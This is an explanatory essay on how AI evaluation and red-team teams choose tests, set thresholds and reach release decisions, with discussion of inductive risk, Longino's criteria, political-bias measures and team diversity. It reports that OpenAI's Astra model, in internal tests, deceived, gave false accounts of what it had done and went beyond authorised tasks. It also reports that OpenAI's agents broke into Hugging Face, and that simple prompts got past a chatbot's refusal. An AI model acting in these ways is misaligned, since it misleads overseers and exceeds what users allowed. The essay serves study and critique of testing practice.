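# Diversity and Dissent in AI Evaluation and Red-Team Teams

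## What evaluation and red-team teams do

AI evaluation is the planned testing of an AI system to learn what it can do or tends to do. Developers test their systems before and after release, and use the results to decide whether to repair, restrict, release or withhold them. Much of this work is technical, but the people who do it also choose which harms to look for, which tests to run, how to score the answers and how bad a result must be to stop a release. Colleagues with the same data can disagree about all of these choices. Readers need to know who makes them, and when, to judge whether a more varied team, an objecting employee or an outside critic can change them.

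An *evaluation* is any planned test with a rule for judging the result. A *benchmark* is an evaluation that uses the same tasks and scoring rule for every system so that people can compare the scores. A *red team* is a group of people, sometimes aided by software, who try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws.

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. As a benchmark, the testers might give it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from pharmacy examinations and compare its score with a rival product's. Patients do not ask multiple-choice questions, so the testers might also plan an evaluation closer to real use. They write 200 messages in which a patient mentions a symptom of overdose in passing, and two doctors judge whether each reply sends the patient to emergency care. The testers decide in advance that the chatbot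 fails if more than two replies do not. The red team works without a fixed list of messages. One member poses as a nurse and asks for the largest dose a child could survive, while another spends an hour posing as a frightened parent who rejects every suggestion to call a doctor. They continue until the chatbot gives dangerous advice or their time runs out.

Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that none does, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from a workshop on AI testing. If the red team fails to get the dangerous advice, the company knows only that these particular people, with the ideas and hours they had, found nothing. So the choice of red-teamers directly affects what a company learns. In a benchmark, the choice of people matters earlier, when somebody writes the questions and the answer key.

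Actual usage is looser than these definitions. Participants in the CSET workshop acknowledged that the field has no agreed best practice for red-teaming, and people often use the term for any attempt to measure what a model can do. Most participants considered an adversarial method essential, though some practitioners disagree.

### Who does the work

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users among the people who red-team AI systems. The AI developer Anthropic has used crowd workers, who take on small paid tasks online, to try to get its systems to produce harmful content. Many volunteers took part in a 2023 event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that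 time.

Evaluators who work for the developer are called *first-party*, and those from a separate organisation *third-party*. Some third parties are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Others are non-profits, such as METR, which tests how AI agents behave when they work on their own, among other things, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. By one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Outsiders bring specialist knowledge and think of probes that the developer's staff may not, but they often have little time. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, after agreeing on five. According to the standard it followed in making that disclosure, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. In a newer arrangement,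 *embedded assessors* work inside the developer for a time, with access to internal material. OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations for this kind of access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these arrangements affect what testers find or say. Zhang and colleagues expected working practices to vary widely between arrangements, but they knew of few if any studies of red-teaming as work. Non-disclosure agreements often hide this work from researchers.

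### From test to release decision

A finding has an effect only if it reaches someone who can act on it. This process is easiest to follow at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, because the company has published the steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot dosing error that killed one patient would fall far below this threshold, and OpenAI handles harms of that size by other means.

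Before any testing, OpenAI staff write a *threat model* for each risk area, a statement of who or what could cause harm, to whom and by what route. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews and approves it. The company also sets two thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open an unprecedented one.

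Every model within the framework's scope then undergoes a set of automated tests. For each test, the staff have set a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects their interpretation, and send it to the advisory group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for closer study, which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory work or tests by outside evaluators. It weighs the scores alongside other evidence, including how sound the tests were. Two members could reach different findings from the same report, because how much evidence people demand depends partly on how bad they think an error in either direction would be (philosophers call this *inductive risk*).

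If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report covering how the harm could occur, which safeguards protect against it, how well they worked in tests and what risk remains. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them too weak and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. He may also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Two months before the framework appeared, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company resolved its safety concerns.

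One finding from 2026 followed at least part of this route. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards.

The written procedure may not match current practice exactly. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In that breach, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes. OpenAI has also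 begun to move the point of decision earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has separate measures for research, internal use and public release.

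Anthropic handles the last steps differently, using risk reports to explain its decisions to continue developing and to release models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes two cases in which others are involved. If the decision rests partly on an argument about how much risk the model adds to what already exists, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board, must approve the report. If the model is highly capable and the company has heavily redacted its risk report, an independent third party reviews the report. Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to ask for an external review themselves and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy.

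In both companies, then, the people who run the tests are somewhat separate from the people who decide. The public usually sees the outcome in a "system card", a report the developer issues with a new model. NPR noted that the cards can give little detail on how testers reached their results. Some outside evaluators publish their own full reports, but evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what reports from their field include.

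### From challenging plans to breaking models

Red teams existed long before AI, and they originally tested plans. Majumdar and colleagues trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. Playing the enemy means looking for weak points in your own side's plan, and intelligence services later set up permanent units to do this. In 1973, Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat, and the Yom Kippur War followed. Military intelligence then created a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra*, "the opposite side", to argue against prevailing assumptions. The "tenth man", who must disagree whenever everyone else agrees, is a partly fictional version of this unit. After the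 attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA formed a unit called Red Cell, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers and officials how to question the assumptions behind a plan.

The National Security Agency had meanwhile brought the practice to computers. From the 1980s, its red teams simulated attacks on classified systems. Engineers had already built these systems, and success was fairly easy to recognise because the testers either got in or did not. Security teams also tested access to buildings and tried to trick employees as a real intruder would.

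When AI developers adopted the term "red team," they kept the practice of attacking a finished product and, according to Majumdar and colleagues, lost most of the rest. Testers typically receive a model and try to make it produce something it should not. An older kind of red team would have asked, before anyone built the medicine chatbot, whether patients needed one and whose interests it might work against. Majumdar and colleagues want such questions asked at every stage, from the first idea to the system's retirement. Their position paper does not survey working red teams, but CSET also observed that most exercises examine a single model apart from the larger system around it. This narrow scope matters for criticism inside a team, because a tester told to break the model has an obvious way to report a dangerous answer but not to report that the company is testing for the wrong thing.

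### Diversity, dissent and uptake

*Dissent* is an expressed objection to a team's choice or conclusion. *Diversity* is difference among the team's members in knowledge, discipline, experience, social position or political outlook. Either can occur without the other. The officers of *Ipcha Mistabra*, whose job was to dissent, could have had the same schooling and careers as the analysts they contradicted. Five engineers from the same university course may argue for a week about whether two missed overdoses or three should count as failure. A pharmacist, a nurse, a programmer and a patient with poor eyesight may all approve the chatbot without objecting if the manager who picked them has already announced the launch date.

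The rules for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group illustrate the distinction. Under OpenAI's framework, the group is meant to provide "a diversity of perspectives" on the evidence. The company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, which it may renew, and also appoints the chair, who makes the group's decisions. A member can object, but the rules give that member no power to delay a release.

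Even an objection that everyone hears may have no effect. A criticism has *uptake* when it changes a test, a threshold or a decision, and it helps to separate three levels:

1. **The team corrects a faulty test.** A nurse points out that the answer key for the chatbot gives an outdated maximum dose, and the testers fix the key.
2. **The team adds a new test.** A tester whose parents speak little English objects that all 200 patient messages are in fluent English, and the team writes another set in the broken English that many patients use.
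3. **A priority, a threshold or a release decision changes.** After the new set goes badly, the company makes safety for these patients a condition of release and postpones the launch.

The first level usually takes little effort and threatens nobody's plans. The third can force a company to give up a product, and managers and directors, not testers, decide whether to grant it. The levels measure how far a criticism reaches, not whether it was right. If the sales department complained that the pass mark for overdoses was too strict and the company lowered it, that would also be third-level uptake.

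A risk can gain or lose priority over time. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in its 2025 revision, saying that the risks did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left them to its usage policies and misuse investigations. A year later, OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation" among the risks in a separate document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

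In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as reported by Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks its users had authorised, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Rai attributes the decision to these results and mentions no objecting employee or outside critic, so the case is evidence that test findings can affect a release decision, but not yet that dissent can. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company should not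 decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

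## How a team chooses its tests, and where value judgments enter

A team makes most of the choices that shape a test result before anyone sees it. The team describes the threat, lists the harms, finds or writes the tests, picks the cases, decides how to score the answers, sets a pass mark and plans a report. Evidence can settle part of each choice. The rest is *value-laden*, meaning that it depends on which outcomes matter and how much. A critic needs to know which part an objection concerns, because more data will not resolve a disagreement about values.

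### The choices in order

A team first chooses a threat model, which for the medicine chatbot might describe a patient who has taken too many tablets and mentions a symptom in passing, or someone who wants to poison a relative and asks for a lethal dose. In a survey of red-teaming software, CSET explained that the threat model determines both which tests are in scope and what counts as a harmful answer. It compared this choice to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank would give them lockpicks and rope if it were worried about burglars, or personnel files if it were worried about con artists. If the team with the lockpicks fails, the bank still does not know whether a clerk would open the vault for a convincing stranger. The chatbot's testers could use poison centre records to estimate how often accidental and deliberate overdoses occur, but they would still have to make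 a value judgment about whether helping one poisoner is worse than overlooking ten accidents.

Some teams avoid the choice by keeping the threat model broad. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six early exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4, Microsoft's on Bing Chat and the public event at DEF CON. Broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped that broad aims would produce varied attacks, but some testers with little time kept probing the same area because harmful answers were easy to get there. Harder areas may have gone entirely untested. If a team does not set priorities, testers under time pressure will set them and will tend to choose what is easy. The review found its cases by searching public reports, and developers have since replaced the systems involved, so it describes past practice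 rather than current practice.

The team next lists possible harms. Doctors can tell the team which drug interactions kill and how quickly. But the list might also include needless trips to hospital, leaks of private information and a condescending tone that discourages patients from asking again. Medical evidence provides no common unit for comparing these with a death. Feffer and colleagues, in a question bank for future exercises, ask teams to record why they prioritized one vulnerability over others and how much risk they would accept. The choice would still not be neutral, but critics could see the team's reasons and object to them specifically.

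The team can then reuse existing tests or write its own. Reusing tests takes less work and allows comparison with rivals, but it means adopting someone else's threat model. Of the 23 tools CSET examined, 18 could run tests directly on a system. Some come with fixed prompts, such as Nvidia's Garak, which concentrates on text that makes a model ignore its instructions. Others, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, let a team build almost any test if it supplies the data and writes the code. A nurse who cannot program may therefore have to accept the threats a tool's developers had in mind. The team can check whether a reused test predicts how the chatbot treats real patients, but it still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a score it can compare with a competitor's.

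Much of the work of choosing a sample is statistical, but some of it requires a judgment about fairness. Suppose that one patient in a hundred writes in broken English. A sample of 200 messages in proportion to real use would include two from such patients. Since the chatbot fails only if it misses more than two overdoses, it could miss both of these and still pass. A chatbot that fails this whole group of patients could therefore pass a test with a statistically sound sample. The team has to decide whether it would be fairer to include more of these patients' messages than a proportional sample would.

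The scoring rule has to cover answers that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. For example, a patient might describe a symptom of overdose, and the chatbot might reply that it "may be worth seeing a doctor soon". Doctors can say what a day's delay would do to the patient, but somebody must decide whether such a weak warning counts as a miss, and what to do if the two doctors disagree. Teams increasingly leave these decisions to another AI model. More than half of the tools in CSET's survey used a model to score answers, and none had built-in support for human scoring. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable these scores were.

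After setting the pass mark, the team decides what to report. Many tools summarise a test as a single number, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. Such numbers are easy to compare, but "two misses in 200" doesn't show that both patients wrote in broken English. A full log contains that information but may be too long for anyone to read. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises and found that the organisers of only three published examples of harmful behaviour, including one that released all 38,961 attacks. Some details are too dangerous to publish, and companies can also have commercial reasons for being selective. Deciding how much the public is entitled to know is a value judgment, even though evidence can show whether a published figure is correct.

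### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that no scientist can avoid value judgments, known as the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. We rightly demand more evidence for the claim about the drug.

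A simple model shows how it applies to a release decision. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous. The company can make two mistakes. If it releases a dangerous system, the cost is C_harm, and if it withholds a safe one, the cost is C_delay. The expected cost of release is *p* × C_harm, and the expected cost of withholding is (1 − *p*) × C_delay. Withholding is the cheaper choice when

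*p* > C_delay / (C_delay + C_harm).

Suppose the testers put the probability *p* at 0.05. If delay counts as 1 unit of loss and harm as 9, the threshold is 0.10, and the company releases the system because *p* is below it. If harm counts as 99 units, the threshold falls to 0.01, and the company withholds the system. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the estimate of how severe the harm would be has changed.

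The formula assumes that withholding a dangerous system causes no loss. If delay causes the same loss whether or not the system is dangerous, the thresholds become 1/9 and 1/99, which leads to the same decisions. Agreeing on the size of the losses is harder than doing this arithmetic. Delay reduces the company's revenue, and it may also deprive patients of good advice. An overdose harms the patient far more than it harms the company. Someone has to decide whose losses count and how to compare them.

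The pass mark involves the same trade-off. If the 200 messages are a random sample of real ones and the team allows two misses, a chatbot that overlooks 3% of overdoses would pass about 6% of the time. A better one that overlooks 1% would fail about 32% of the time through bad luck in the sample. If the team allowed no misses, the worse chatbot would pass only about 0.2% of the time, but the better one would fail about 87% of the time. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of error but require more testing. Probability theory gives these figures, but to choose between the pass marks, the team must decide which error is worse.

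Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument, set a limit on the role of values in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). Values may influence how much evidence people demand, but they may not take the place of evidence. A manager who badly wants to launch the chatbot can argue for a looser pass mark, but his hopes are no reason to think that the chatbot misses fewer overdoses.

### Can testers leave the values to others?

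Richard Jeffrey thought Rudner had misdescribed the scientist's job. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. One result can inform many decisions with different stakes, so no single threshold would suit them all. A chatbot that is safe enough for a hospital where a pharmacist reads every answer could be too dangerous for a phone app. On Jeffrey's view, the testers would tell both the hospital and the app maker that *p* is 0.05, and each would decide whether to use the chatbot given its own stakes.

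Rudner had expected this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.05 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.05. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a statement about that confidence. The point is still open to debate. A more practical difficulty for evaluation teams is that they have to say what "dangerous" covers and collect data on it before they can report the probability that a system is dangerous.

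*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) shows how early values can enter a study. In one of its examples, rats were exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, while leaving them out makes it more likely that a real hazard goes unnoticed. Any probability later calculated from the counts depends on that decision. The doctors who score the chatbot face the same choice. Suppose it clearly misses one overdose and gives weak warnings for four others. It passes with one miss if the doctors accept weak warnings, but fails with five if they don't.

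A defender of Jeffrey could ask the team to report both counts and publish all 200 replies so that anyone could rescore them. This would be an improvement, and it would deal with most disputes about pass marks, since readers could apply their own. But readers could rescore only the replies to messages the team sent. If the testers left out patients who write in broken English, the reported probability won't cover those patients, and a buyer who cares about them can't correct it. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works fairly well for the last choices in the sequence, but poorly for the threat model, the list of harms and the sample.

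### Longino's conditions for effective criticism

If testers cannot keep values out, the results may seem to reflect only the preferences of whoever ran the tests. Helen Longino addressed this problem in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) by treating objectivity as a property of communities rather than individuals. People rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares, so she argued that a community becomes more objective as people with other assumptions criticise its work and it responds to them. She set out four conditions for this, which she refined in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002).

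Criticism needs recognised *venues*, such as journals, conferences or, in a company, a review meeting that can reopen a test plan. It also needs *uptake*, which means the community does not have to accept every objection, but its views must change over time in response to good ones. Critics and defenders need *shared standards* to appeal to, or they can only state conflicting preferences. The last condition is *tempered equality of intellectual authority*. Rank and money should not decide whose argument wins, though the equality is "tempered" because people differ in what they know. A nurse's view of how patients describe pain should carry weight even if she is the most junior person in the room, but it need not carry as much on a question of statistics.

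A company can meet some of Longino's conditions and not others. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a venue for criticism and works from a written framework, but it can only make recommendations to the company's leadership, which appoints its members and makes the final decisions. The conditions are a philosophical account of what makes criticism work, not a finding about which teams catch more faults. They still help in examining a real evaluation, because each one raises a question about who could have changed what.

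### Two measures of political bias

OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) in October 2025, and Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that November. Both describe tests of whether the companies' chatbots favour one side in politics. The subject was politically sensitive for the companies too, and Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, pointed out that Anthropic was advertising its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke" AI.

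| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 questions: 100 topics, each worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair taking opposite sides |
| Main definition of bias | Faults in a single answer: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side only, or refusing without good reason | A difference in how helpful the two answers in a pair are |
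| Grader | GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI model | Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model |
| Main result | Bias scores about 30% lower for GPT-5 models than for earlier ones | Even-handed in 95% of pairs for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Sonnet 4.5 |

The definitions can lead to opposite verdicts. A chatbot that flatters everyone might tell an angry liberal that conservatives are cruel and an angry conservative that liberals are destroying the country, with equal eloquence. Anthropic's main measure could rate this pair as even-handed because both users got equally helpful answers, while OpenAI's grader should penalise both answers for amplifying the user's views. A researcher could find out which behaviour users dislike more, but that would not settle which one should count as "bias". Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it. Stanford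 HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) called true neutrality impossible but described eight techniques for approximating it.

A critic could also contest the prompts. OpenAI found that strongly worded liberal questions drew more bias from its models than strongly worded conservative ones. The models could be the cause, or the liberal questions could have been more inflammatory. People from both parties could rate the wording to test this. They could also check OpenAI's labels. For example, many conservatives would disagree that the tone was "neutral" in a liberal question that asked how we can claim to support "family values" if we do not trust women to make their own reproductive choices.

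MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, objected to OpenAI's conclusion that bias arises mainly under emotionally charged questioning. It said it got biased answers to plain questions, such as which party was more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown. Its prompt demanded a one-word answer before the explanation, which left the chatbot little room for balance. A few such prompts can reveal a weakness but cannot show how common it is. Edwards (2025) made a different criticism in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, arguing that the contents of OpenAI's paper did not match its language of objectivity.

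OpenAI's most striking figure depends on the choice of denominator. Using the same method on a sample of real traffic, the company estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, and OpenAI acknowledged that the low figure partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are. If one response in a thousand dealt with politics, a rate of 0.01% of all responses would amount to 10% of the political ones. Both rates would be accurate, but they would give readers very different impressions.

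Each company used one of its own models as the grader, and that model was also among those being tested. Anthropic checked for favouritism by having GPT-5 grade a sample as well. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. However, graders can easily agree when most pairs pass. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes to the study, also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is 0 if graders agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. For these two it was 0.55, which Anthropic called moderate. With 92% agreement, a kappa of 0.55 implies that the graders would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance alone.

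The disagreements also followed a pattern. They were largest for Llama 4, a Meta model that scored only 66% under Anthropic's grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive case. Claude failed such pairs. The graders had the same instructions but in effect applied different standards, and more computing would not show which standard is right. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, reduced two of the risks. Judges rescored some answers with the countries' names hidden, and the main judge came from a company whose models were not under test, though a judge without a stake in the result can still apply a contestable standard of fairness.

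Anthropic made a less visible choice in measuring how often a model mentions the other side. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46%, and Anthropic presented a higher percentage as a sign that a model considers counterarguments more often. But the percentage counts answers rated 4 or 5 on a scale described in the technical notes, where 1 is a clear, confident argument and 5 is an answer so heavily qualified that its position is hard to make out. A user who asked for a persuasive essay might reasonably consider a high score a defect.

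By Longino's conditions, Anthropic did more than OpenAI to make criticism possible. It released the prompts, the grader's instructions and the cut-offs, so outsiders could change any of them and run the test again. OpenAI published examples and a simplified version of the instructions. It has also reported feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. These are venues for criticism, but they would lead to uptake only if an objection changed the prompts, the definition or the grader. Anthropic corrected an error eleven days after publication, raising Sonnet 4.5's figure for acknowledging opposing views from 28% to 35%, but did not say who had found it. If a critic did, the correction was uptake at the lowest level, since it left the definition of bias unchanged.

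### Later tests, different answers

Anthropic has kept using its measure. In a 2026 update on elections, it reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026 it claimed 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the new result. It ran 36 pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated two of the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That test is too small and too different in design to confirm or refute the 99%. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to its 2025 evaluation.

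Outsiders who made other choices got quite different results. In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put political questions to several models and classified the arguments in their answers as left- or right-leaning (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides otherwise, according to The Decoder. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the left-only share was 80%, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in more than 90% of its answers. These results don't contradict Anthropic's scores, because a model can argue equally well for either side on request and still lean one way when a user simply asks a question. The *Post* also limited answers to 30 words, which makes it harder to include both sides.

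Choices that seem minor can also change the results. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave a standard political questionnaire to eight models in 14 languages and varied details such as the instructions and the order of the options. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their measured position depended significantly on the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format. A team that reports only one version of such a test has picked one result out of many, perhaps without knowing it. Other researchers have used the public instead of an AI grader. Harrison (2025) described a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models. This measures perceived bias, which matters for trust but could differ from any measure based on the content of the answers.

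In October 2026, a dispute arose over which system to test. The research studio Convovo used the interface for software developers to tell models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American election races, without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92%. OpenAI objected that most people use the ChatGPT app, which had declined to answer the same question. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, replied that simple prompts could get around the app's refusal. Data can show how many people use each interface and how easily the safeguards can be bypassed. Deciding whether a company should be responsible for a preference that appears only when someone insists on it is a value judgment about the threat model.

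### Why results often lead to no action

Even a team that settles all of these questions may not know what to do with the result. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, in fields including healthcare, law and education (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Seventeen described difficulty turning test results into improvements. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, so 17 in 19 is not an estimate for the whole industry. The interviewees were also product staff, not red-teamers at the companies that train the models.

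Part of the problem is technical. A product's answer depends on the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves and various settings, and a low score does not show which of these is at fault. One team asked a young Black woman to try its chatbot, and she found it patronising, which the developers had not noticed. They accepted the criticism and wanted to act on it, but could not tell whether to change the tone of the instructions, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies.

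In other cases nobody had decided what a bad score would mean. One interviewee's team measured "groundedness", or how far the chatbot's answers rested on the customer's documents. Her colleagues chose it because it was the option they rejected least. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, "no one answers". She suspected that the company might ignore results it did not like. The team had set no threshold for an acceptable score, which postponed the value judgment that Rudner described. A team that has already worked on a product for months when the scores arrive has strong reasons to choose a lenient threshold.

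Timing made this worse. Another interviewee described raising a problem late in development, only for colleagues to launch anyway and promise to fix it later. The known faults then stayed in the product because nobody would pay to fix them. His remedy was for the team to start by listing the harms that must not happen, derive requirements from that list and tie every test to one of them, so that a failed test shows which requirement the product has broken. For the medicine chatbot, two missed overdoses would then break a requirement that managers had accepted before testing began. Someone would still have to persuade managers to accept it, and ten of the 19 interviewees said they had to campaign inside their organisations to get any time and money for evaluation.

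## What a more varied team finds

One product team in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews did not learn that its chatbot was patronising until it asked a young Black woman to try it. Her reaction suggests that people unlike the developers notice faults the developers miss, but one case cannot show how often this happens, or whether any outsider would have reacted the same way. Studies of varied teams also differ in what they measure. A varied team might find more flaws than a uniform one in the same time, or it might find about as many but different ones, which is useful if the existing team keeps finding the same kind. It might also read the same answers and only rate them differently, as when two doctors disagree about whether "may be worth seeing a doctor soon" counts as a warning.

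### How differences between testers could help

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe a risk they call *perspectival homogenization*. It occurs when some step in designing or evaluating an AI system shuts out relevant disagreement, or reduces its influence, without good reason. A company that hired only doctors to test the medicine chatbot would shut out patients. If it invited two patients and averaged their ratings with those of 50 doctors, it would reduce the patients' influence. The company loses nothing by discarding an objection from someone who misread a label, because that disagreement isn't relevant.

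Fazelpour and Fleisher want teams to look for this risk at every step, not only in the finished system. Different teams often carry out the steps, and the people who label the data may never see how the model behaves. The risk can affect a single system that resembles no other, unlike the similar errors that can arise when many organisations rely on similar models.

Fazelpour and Fleisher's framework suggests four ways difference could improve a team's work. The simplest is that people with different backgrounds often know different things. A nurse knows how patients describe pain, a pharmacist knows which tablets look alike, and a programmer knows how to hide an instruction in a pasted document. Fazelpour and Fleisher expect this to help with tasks that are complex, uncertain or dependent on local knowledge, and to matter little in routine work. For example, a team of mixed nationalities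 will not be better than a team from one country at checking 1,000 multiple-choice answers against a key.

What one member knows helps the team only if the others hear about it, and a mixed group may also be better at sharing knowledge. People in a socially uniform group tend to overestimate how much knowledge they share, so they leave things unsaid, and they feel more pressure to conform. In a mixed group, people expect disagreement, prepare for it and explain more. Open disagreement also helps, because each side has to give reasons and looks for flaws in the other's case. These benefits depend on members being able to talk to one another, in an organisation where junior people can speak freely, so a company that sends 50 varied testers a form to fill in alone gets none of them.

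Experience can also give people what feminist philosophers call a *standpoint*, a set of concepts and habits of attention that members of a disadvantaged group develop by thinking together about their situation and resisting it. Group members are more likely to have a standpoint, but not all do, and outsiders who take part in this work can gain one too. Someone who has spent years helping a disability organisation document how software fails blind people is probably an expert on those failures, while a patient with poor eyesight may not be. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore advise companies to work with community leaders and advocacy groups. A company that recruits only by demographic category may miss the insight it wanted and still be confident it has included everyone.

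Disagreement can also warn people that their own judgment may be unreliable. If two careful doctors disagree about whether a reply would send a patient to hospital, each has some reason to be less sure, even before hearing the other's argument. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence. It is useful only if the people who disagree are competent and someone records the disagreement, because a manager who sees only the final score won't know there was any reason for doubt.

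Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement matters for factual questions as well as subjective ones, such as whether a joke is offensive. Many AI researchers assume it matters only for subjective ones. Whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon is a factual question, but answering it takes knowledge of biology, of attackers and of the model, and few people have all three. Their paper is a philosophical argument that draws on research in other fields, and it does not test the benefits of disagreement in AI teams.

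### Estimating and searching

Variety affects a team's estimates differently from its searches. Suppose three testers guess how many of 100 overdose messages the medicine chatbot will miss. They guess 8, 12 and 16, and the true number is 10. Their average guess is 12, which is wrong by 2, so its squared error is 4. The testers' own squared errors are 4, 4 and 36, with an average of 14.67. The variance, which measures how widely the guesses spread around their average, is (16 + 0 + 16) / 3 = 10.67. These figures illustrate what Scott Page, in *The Difference* (2007), called the diversity prediction theorem:

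squared error of the average = average squared error − variance

4 = 14.67 − 10.67

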